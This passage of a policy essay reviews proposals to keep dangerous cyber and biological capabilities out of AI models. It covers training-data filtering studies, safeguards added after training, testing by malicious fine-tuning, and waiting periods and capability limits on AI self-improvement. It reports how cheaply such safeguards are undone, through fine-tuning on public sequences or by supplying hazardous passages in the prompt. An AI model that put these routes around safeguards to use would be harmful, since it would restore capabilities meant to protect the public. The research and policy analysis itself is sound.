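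The closest thing to a measured effect comes from comparing Opus 4.7 with the previous model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's launch chart put Opus 4.7 at 73.1% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 at 73.8%, a difference of about ten tasks out of 1,507, which could be chance. The lack of improvement is more interesting, because Opus 4.7 was notably better at software engineering. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, similarly rated Opus 4.7 about level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability and ahead of it in general capabilities.

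Even this comparison is uncertain. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's earlier tests of Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 only 67% on CyberGym, which would make Opus 4.7 about six points better. The launch chart gives Opus 4.6 73.8%. The two figures may come from different test set-ups, and if so, the launch chart's is probably the fairer comparison. On the Firefox test, both models were close to zero for full exploits, so there was little left to reduce.

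The Opus 4.7 experiment is therefore weak evidence that a developer can hold cyber skill roughly steady while general coding improves, and no evidence that a developer can remove the skill. The later models also don't show that the restraint lasted. Opus 5, released three months after Opus 4.7, produced full exploits in more than half of its attempts on the Firefox test. However, Anthropic says only that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, not that it tried again to reduce the skill, so the rise doesn't show that the method failed.

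A proper experiment would train two copies of a model in the same way except for the reduction method, then compare their scores on exploiting flaws, repairing them and writing ordinary code. The repair score matters most for policy because, if it fell as far as the exploit score, the developer would have made the model worse at security in general, including defensive work.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Anthropic was still restricting access to the models with the strongest cyber skills instead of removing those skills.

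### Training a model in order to test it

A result test creates a problem for a ban because testers may have to try to train a capability into a model to show that the model lacks it. This is especially true when anyone can download the model's weights, because an attacker can fine-tune the model too.

In August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe this method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system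 to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other companies' open-weight models, gpt-oss might have marginally increased the biological capabilities available, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

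OpenAI's experiment was a responsible step before an irreversible release, but it would have breached a training ban under most of the tests. OpenAI wanted the models to become more dangerous, chose the tasks for that reason and rewarded success. The experiment might have passed only a result test, because the models didn't become dangerous enough to fail it. It also doesn't rule out that someone with better methods could make the models more dangerous.

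Testers can avoid some of this by using a version of the model that rarely or never refuses, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But testing that version may reveal little about what the model could do after a few weeks of targeted training. If a ban allowed only this kind of testing, testers would miss capabilities that an attacker could bring out cheaply.

An exemption for testing would need limits, or a developer could carry on with the forbidden training and call it an evaluation. At a minimum, I think it would have to cover the following:

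- The developer would need approval in advance for a particular question, such as whether an attacker with a given budget could teach the model to enhance a virus. The budget would set how much training the testers could do.
- The testers would work on a separate copy of the model, on isolated machines, with security for the weights that matches the capability they are trying to produce.
- Nobody could release that copy, use it for other work, or train another model on its outputs.
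- The developer would delete the copy when the test was over, and restrict access to the training tasks and graders as tightly as to the weights.

If the company deleted only the weights, it could still repeat the training, since the tasks and graders are most of what it needs. It could also reuse them on later models. Training next year's stronger model on a set of virology exercises could make it far more dangerous than the model the exercises were built to test.

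Testers can reduce the danger by using harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing a safe microbe instead of a pathogen. This makes an accident or leak less serious, but a model that learns general laboratory skills may still be able to apply them to a pathogen. Isolation can also fail, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### "Specially trained" on biological data

*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template METR hosts for companies whose models are well behind the frontier, combines a data test with a result test. It is labelled an example draft and names no individual author. Many of its details are placeholders, and it doesn't bind anyone unless a company adopts it.

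A developer that follows the draft may treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if it scores below set levels on general benchmarks and on cheap tests of dangerous capabilities, and was not "specially trained" on chemical or biological data, such as gene or protein sequences. If the model fails any of these conditions, the developer has to run more intensive tests and adopt safeguards that match the results. The draft therefore does not forbid special training, but it requires closer scrutiny of models that have had it.

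The draft later explains the phrase, at least for biology, as training more heavily on biological data than is typical for a large language model. A model built to design proteins would count as specially trained, but a general model trained on virology textbooks would not if other models were trained on them too. A small company can apply this test without knowing how each document affects the model. But the baseline depends on what other developers do, so if every developer doubled the share of biology in its training data, no model would count as specially trained.

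METR's draft also requires low scores on capability tests, so a model that picks up dangerous knowledge from ordinary data should score too high to pass. For models that need the more intensive tests, the draft allows testers to fine-tune on harmful tasks to find out what a determined attacker could achieve. A company that turned "specially trained" into an outright ban on such training would have to exempt its own testers.

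### The purpose criterion of the Biological Weapons Convention

The best-known purpose test in arms control is in Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Member states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms, so it also covers newly invented pathogens. Because the test is based on purpose, a laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine.

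The wording is stricter than a test of intent, because a state must be able to justify the type and quantity of what it holds. A state could probably justify keeping a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but almost certainly not a tonne, even if it sincerely intended to use it for vaccine research.

A similar rule for AI would require a developer to show that a capability has a peaceful justification. A developer could easily justify the ability to find flaws in software. The ability to help make a virus spread more easily between people would be much harder to justify in a product for the general public, but a company might be able to justify it in a model available only to a few vaccine laboratories.

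Article I covers retaining an agent as well as developing it, which suggests a way to deal with capabilities that a developer did not seek. A developer whose repair model unexpectedly learned to write exploits would not be at fault for having trained it, but would need a justification for keeping the weights. Without one, it would have to delete them or go back to an earlier version. This would be fairer than a pure result test and stricter than a pure purpose test, although a company that had spent heavily on a model would presumably find a justification if it could.

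The treaty's reference to quantity is hard to apply to AI models. The amount of a pathogen someone stores is some evidence of how they plan to use it, but models have no equivalent measure, because a single copy of the weights can serve a few vaccine researchers or, once stolen, any number of attackers.

Defensive testing has also led to disputes under the convention. In 2001, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to see how well it worked. The American government considered the project defensive and therefore legal. Critics pointed out that Article I separately forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes, and that the United States would have been alarmed to find another country secretly doing the same.

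## Keeping a capability out by removing training data

A developer bound by a result test would need to produce a model that lacks the forbidden capability even with its safeguards off. Filtering the training data is the most direct way to attempt this, because it leaves less in the model to suppress later. The published experiments mostly concern biology and use models far smaller than the ones companies sell, so they are limited evidence about frontier models.

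### How to filter a training set

For a rule about pathogens, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Define the hazardous material. Software can't apply a phrase like "dangerous virology", so researchers usually start from a reference collection, such as papers on how viruses become more transmissible.
2. Classify the documents. A training set can contain hundreds of millions, so a keyword search or small model does most of the work.
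3. Remove whatever scores above a chosen cut-off, and add other text so that the model still trains on the same amount. A lower cut-off catches more hazardous papers but also deletes more vaccine research.
4. Train the model from scratch, along with a twin that sees the unfiltered data.
5. Test both models on the hazardous subject and on its harmless neighbours, such as school biology and medicine.

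Training a second, otherwise identical model on unfiltered data is expensive, but without that comparison a developer can't tell whether a model is bad at virology because of the filter or because it is a weak model.

### Deep Ignorance

The largest open experiment on text is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) each. They tried to keep out facts that are fairly harmless themselves but related to biological weapons, and measured the models' knowledge of these facts with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

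To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The stronger version of the filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training, which used a richer mix of instructional and specialist text. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

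A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer, whereas random guessing would give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

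The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the hazardous papers. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training.

The filter failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well because they could still reason about a passage on a subject that had been removed from their training data. A model with a search tool could presumably find such passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little help when the material is easy to find. That argument seems weaker for material that is public but hard to interpret,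 since a novice would need much of the help with interpretation.

They also added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the training data, which is close to the false learning that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Adding them worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often increased the models' scores on the test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

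### Anthropic's filtering study

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six kinds of classifier, then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and the other on an unfiltered data set of the same size.

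Anthropic reports a 33% reduction in harmful capability, measured as the share of the unfiltered model's small advantage over guessing that the filter removed. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing gives 25%. The loss is probably real, since the reported uncertainty is only 0.4 points on each score, and performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment can't show how well the method would work on a model that scores much higher.

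The study also shows that a filter is hard to judge in advance. A classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on test documents that Anthropic had generated. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter. They suggest that the real documents differed too much from the generated ones. They chose a much smaller classifier, partly because running Sonnet over the whole collection would have cost too much. They did not test whether fine-tuning could undo the filter.

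### Filtering by token, and parts that can be cut out

Deleting whole documents is a crude way to keep a capability out. A news story about farming may contain one sentence on how a bacterium spreads, and a filter has to keep that sentence or delete the whole story. Keeping it may matter because even small amounts of text can contribute to a capability. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages that included only occasional small amounts of French, and researchers could still get basic French out of it.

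Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a blank marker.

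With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents deleted, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one's output described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology but not in subjects further from medicine.

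A model ignorant of a subject may be unable to recognise dangerous questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal here requires little more than telling familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, that ability wouldn't help a model tell dangerous medicine from safe medicine when it has seen neither.

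Another approach is to let the model learn the hazardous subject but confine that knowledge to parameters the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small share of the model's parameters for this purpose. When a training document is labeled hazardous, only the reserved parameters change. When a document is labeled safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Documents with uncertain labels can change all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

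The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In one test, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from under one million tokens. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all of them. Once the model starts storing Spanish in the reserved part, unlabelled Spanish mostly ends up there too.

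In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. It retained less knowledge of biology than filtered models with the same general knowledge, but needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach a given level of general knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea by adding several small modules to one model, each reserved for a different subject. A developer can then switch modules on or off to change which capabilities the model has.

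This method would suit a company that wants to serve both vetted virologists and the public, but it fits poorly with a training ban because the developer does train the hazardous capability, and the complete model exists until someone deletes the reserved part. On the strict reading, that is a breach no matter how well the deletion works. A rule that permitted the method would have to specify when the deletion must happen and whether the company may keep a copy of the complete model.

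### How well the safeguards survive retraining

Fine-tuning is the natural way to compare these methods with safeguards added after training. The experiments used unlearning and a related method called circuit breaking. Both are meant to disrupt the model's internal processing of a subject.

| Experiment | Safeguard added after training | Change made during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, weapons-related biology, 6.9 billion parameters | Circuit breaking gave less than a tenth of the resistance | Filtering resisted up to 10,000 steps |
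| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia biology, 254 million parameters | Attackers undid unlearning in 50 steps | Filtering lasted 325 to 350 steps, and the removable part 350 |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Unlearning is the baseline | Attackers needed 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document filtering and 13 times as many to undo blanked-out tokens |

The pretraining methods were more robust in each comparison, but by very different margins. Rathi and Radford found document filtering only modestly more robust than unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times more robust than circuit breaking. The studies differed in subject matter, models and the safeguards used for comparison, so it's hard to say which result a frontier developer should expect.

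Safeguards added after training can also fail by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the fine-tuning included no hazardous biology. The filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge, because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

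Even so, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands more. By a later estimate, reversing their filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable papers to train on. Getting those papers may be the main obstacle. WMDP's data sets and questions are fairly harmless and cost over $200,000 to create, and a dangerous collection might take much rarer expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how good the collection has to be to reverse the filter.

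Circuit breaking's one advantage is that it also disrupts the model's use of hazardous information in a prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant passage in the prompt.

### Models trained on biological sequences

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, predicting missing parts of a sequence much as a language model predicts missing words. Scientists use them to design proteins or estimate what a mutation will do. Their developers often publish the weights, which makes refusals and monitoring nearly useless, so several developers have left viral data out of training.

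Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world, is the best-known case. Its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Some of the same researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses. This made it better at predicting human viral sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 could escape immunity.

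This shows that returning the data restored some ability, but not how much the filter had removed, because nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for another kind of model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of the existing ESM-2 family. They trained some models on all the proteins, some without any viral proteins, and some without proteins from viruses that infect humans.

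In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The largest unfiltered model did substantially better than the smallest on both viral and non-viral proteins. With the same increase in size, the models trained without viral proteins improved just as much on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. The filter therefore had a greater effect on viral-protein performance in larger models.

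Most of the loss in that average came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the largest filtered model was almost as good as the unfiltered one. ESM-2 models are comparatively weak on viral proteins, so the unfiltered model may have had little ability with influenza to lose. Still, a developer that reported only the average could claim success even though the filter barely reduced the model's ability on one of the most worrying families.

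The filter was also cheap to reverse. After fine-tuning on viral sequences, the models predicted viral proteins about as well as if their training data had never been filtered. Fine-tuning the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding the sequences, since most are already public.

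All of these tests measure skill at predicting viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how that skill translates into danger. The researchers also trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

If an attacker can use public data to undo a filter, one response is to restrict access to that data. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, which classify data by what an AI model could learn from it. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels but do not correspond to them.

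| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below, which is the vast majority | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures that reveal general patterns in viruses of eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs, download limits and checks for unusual activity |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new hosts, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Verified identity, hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
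| 3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on altered viruses with pandemic potential that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains | Screening in advance, inside a secure research environment with further checks |

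In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take out only results that have passed a check. If they train a model on highly hazardous data there, they are not allowed to take out its weights. Health researchers already work with patient records this way, although not on the scale of large AI training runs.

Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict so little data partly because open data speeds up research and lets scientists check each other's work. They also think that a small part of the data creates most of the danger. A genome alone is a poor guide to how a virus behaves in a body, because that behavior also depends on many other processes in cells and organisms. A model should therefore learn more about making a virus transmissible from experiments that link particular mutations to transmission. These experiments require money and skill, so fewer people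 produce the data, whereas computing power and code are widely available.

The proposed rules would apply only to newly created data, and would stop applying to any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classifications and hear the hardest cases. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories, and scientists would get a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

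The boundaries are still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the American policy on high-risk life-sciences research for requiring scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment, but define levels 1 to 4 with the same phrase. They acknowledge that the levels are preliminary and want the board to replace such wording with specific virus families, data types and quantities.

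They also acknowledge that the scheme would need revision if larger models could predict viral fitness well enough from sequences alone, because the experimental data at levels 3 and 4 would then matter less. Several existing models already make predictions this way. The protein study is somewhat reassuring. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that the models couldn't easily fill the gap from other viruses. But two researchers worked on both papers, so independent replication would be useful.

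### What filters miss

Shilov and colleagues note that the data-filtering classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous documents only if more than half of what it flags is harmless. A developer can accept losing that harmless text, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or let more hazardous documents through. Rathi and Radford report that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer sets a low cut-off for removal and has enough computing power to make up for the lost text. This works reasonably well for a subject as small as weapons-related virology, but filtering subjects closer to the centre of biology would lose more useful text and take more computing power to offset.

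Companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to judge them well. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Some filters don't target weapons-related content at all. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for the future. Companies could therefore easily satisfy a law that required only "data filtering".

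### Whether a capable model can work out what is missing

A strong enough model might reconstruct a deleted fact from the rest of biology. The protein experiments showed a small sign of this. Maiwald and colleagues took a model that had never seen viral proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral ones. This closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. On a separate set of measurements, chosen to be unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, it closed 33% of the gap. Ordinary, permitted training can therefore recover part of a capability that a filter removed. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so a gap between the two remained.

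Defenders of filtering can point out that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments and in the protein study. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* for language models of up to 5 billion parameters. The gap grows because larger unfiltered models learn the hazardous subject faster, while larger filtered models gain little from their extra capacity.

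I don't think these experiments settle the question for frontier models, because none of the models tested could plan an investigation, search the literature and test its own conclusions. A model that can do research may be able to recover a missing fact as a scientist would, and the trend from small models doesn't show when that starts to happen. The *Deep Ignorance* models needed someone to give them the right abstract, and a more capable model needs less help finding it.

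### What defenders would lose

A company can supply filtered knowledge separately to a vaccine laboratory that needs it, though it can't switch that knowledge back on in the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of dual-use papers for trusted users only. The model would use these papers just as it could use hazardous information that an attacker put in a prompt. Removable modules would also work, probably better, since some evidence suggests that supplying knowledge after pretraining is less effective than including it from the start.

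Only a company that keeps the weights can use either option. For open models, the secure research environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would let vetted scientists train their own models. This would be slow and fairly expensive, and small laboratories might need public money to take part. The loss would be modest for data on enhanced pandemic viruses, which few people need, but much larger if officials gradually extended the top levels to ordinary virology.

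### Adding the data back

The $80 protein experiment is the hardest result for supporters of filtering to answer, because an attacker needs only the model's weights, modest skill and public sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal wouldn't prevent such an attack, since it does not restrict existing data. It could at best keep future models from learning about variants that nobody has yet created or measured.

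The objection is much weaker for a model whose weights stay inside the company. A customer who gets past a filtered model's refusals still finds little hazardous knowledge. Only a thief or an insider could retrain the model freely, and they would also need a good collection of hazardous papers. Filtering therefore adds the most protection when the developer also protects the weights. Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for sequence models and recommend controlling either the models or the data needed to retrain them.

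Because retraining can restore a removed capability, a result test also needs a limit on how much retraining the testers may do. The limit would have to cover data as well as computing, because testers with unlimited viral sequences could make every protein model of this kind fail, filtered or not. In most cases, the data limit will probably determine whether a model passes.

### Rare facts and general skills

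Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in few documents and that a model can't easily derive from anything else. For example, one WMDP question is about which mutations appeared when H5N1 bird flu became able to spread through the air between mammals. The answer comes from a few experiments. A model trained without documents about them can understand the question but still have to guess the answer.

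The protein results suggest that filtering can also limit skills that depend on patterns found only in particular data. Predicting mutations in a retrovirus takes more than recalling a fact, but the models learned to do it largely from retrovirus data.

Filtering training data seems to work less well on a model's conduct than on its knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any data. Filtering is therefore unlikely to make a model refuse to help with a weapon, even if it keeps the model from learning how.

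Practical help with biology falls somewhere in between. A novice making a known pathogen needs facts, but also needs someone to explain why an experiment failed. WMDP mostly tests knowledge of facts. A filtered model with good general laboratory knowledge might still help a novice who had found a protocol elsewhere, but none of these filtering experiments measured that.

Cyber skill is the capability least suited to removal by filtering training data. Even if a developer deleted every published exploit and security textbook, the model would still learn how programs work, how they fail and how to test them. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to general improvements in coding and reasoning. A filter broad enough to prevent such skills would probably have to remove much of the code from the training data, and with it the model's ability to write and repair software.

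## Limits on self-improvement and on overall capability

Skill at AI research is about as hard to filter out as cyber skill, because it consists mostly of coding, reasoning and planning. For example, to test whether a model learns faster when it sees its training data in a different order, a researcher has to write code, debug it, run a small trial, decide whether any gain is real and plan a larger trial. A model that can do all this for a weather-forecasting program can do most of it for AI.

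A developer could delete every machine-learning paper from the training data and still do little to limit self-improvement. The *Deep Ignorance* models did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract, and a company that uses a model for research gives it internal code and experimental results. Filtering might keep an unpublished training recipe out of a model sold to customers, but it can't keep the recipe from a model working inside the company that invented it.

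Most proposals therefore limit how a company may use a new model, how quickly one generation may follow another, or how capable any model may become, rather than restricting the training data.

### How far AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence because METR had extensive access to the company. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80% of the speed-up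 to Anthropic's own use of AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

Outsiders can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. But the estimate is right at a threshold in Anthropic's own policy, which counts a doubled pace of progress, plausibly due in part to automated research, as a sign of a highly capable model. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

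Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, quotes that disclosure in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. He distinguishes weak recursion, where a technology is used to make more and better versions of itself (as when smiths used iron tools to make iron), from strong recursion, where a technology plans and builds its own successor. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion, partly because people probably still specify most of the tasks in METR's finding.

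The distinction matters for drafting a rule because a ban on any use of AI in AI development would forbid practices that go back years, including the automated monitors that OpenAI expanded during its training halt. Ball opposes such a ban but supports laws that keep people in control of how companies develop AI. Amodei's proposal also targets strong recursion and would slow progress toward it.

### A wait before a model helps build its successors

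On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he called this a "promising" way to keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary. The wait would give people time to study the new model before using it to develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend it.

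Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to develop future models. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

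The waiting period restricts internal use rather than training. A developer may train the best automated researcher it can, as long as it then keeps the model off certain work for a few weeks.

The exemption is sensible because the newest model may be the best at finding flaws in the company's security or in its own training, but it is also the easiest part of the rule to stretch. Ball points out that research on alignment and on models' internal workings can improve capabilities too. For example, a tool that detects where a model's reasoning goes wrong helps people supervise the model, but it could also provide a better reward signal for training the next one. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether a project qualifies for the exemption. A stricter rule would let the new model do the safety work but keep the resulting code and data out of any more capable model until the wait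 ended.

The rule also needs a definition of the frontier. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues that nobody can measure it. A company could reasonably disagree with a regulator about whether a model that is better at mathematics but worse at coding has advanced the frontier. And if the restriction starts only when training ends, a company might use a copy saved a week earlier for research. A law would have to cover saved copies, and probably smaller models distilled from the new one.

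### How many generations fit into a year

In the simplest self-improvement loop, a model designs its successor, the company trains it, and the successor immediately starts designing the next model. If training takes T days and a wait adds W days, the loop completes 365 ÷ (T + W) generations a year. With 30 days of training and no wait, that is about 12. The table adds a slower and a faster case, and leaves out design time.

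| Training time per generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A wait between generations slows self-improvement least when each generation takes a long time to train. With 120 days of training, Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce output by about a third of a generation a year. If AI research cut training to five days, the same wait would remove almost three-quarters of the generations. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would limit the loop to six generations a year and a 90-day wait to four.

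*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists factors that might slow such a loop anyway, including the need to retrain models from scratch, the cost of large experiments and diminishing returns to new ideas, but it treats none of them as decisive. Better research could also weaken the first two by making training and experiments more efficient, but it would not shorten a waiting period set by law.

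However, the arithmetic applies only if each model waits for help from the one before it, and older models remain available during the wait. Suppose a company starts a 30-day training run on the first day of every month and observes a 60-day wait after each run. January's model becomes available for research around the start of April, in time to help design April's model. Older models design the February and March models. The company still produces 12 models a year, but each one draws on help from the model three before it, so the chain that runs from January to April, July and October contains only four models.

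A wait between models slows the compounding. If each step doubled the speed of research, 12 steps would multiply it by 4,096 and four steps by 16. The actual gains would depend on computing power and on how much useful work the older models could do, and nobody knows either well enough to predict the gains. A wait doesn't limit the size of each step. A company that may take only four steps a year has a reason to put more computing power and more new ideas into each one, which would make every new model harder to study in the time available.

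### OpenAI's limits on capability relative to people

OpenAI proposes to limit how capable the models themselves become. Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks AI could produce a rapid succession of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He bases this partly on mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when one new model suddenly began producing groundbreaking results. He considers a similar jump plausible in AI research.

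An OpenAI scientist wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow. Altman backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

Eight days later, on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles. OpenAI now calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. It also wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. To pass the first threshold, developers would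 mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

The proposal applies the if-then structure of the Preparedness Framework to general capability and to the whole industry. Development would halt when a limit was reached and resume once a set condition was met. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the announcement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

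### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not trained on. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over N tokens:

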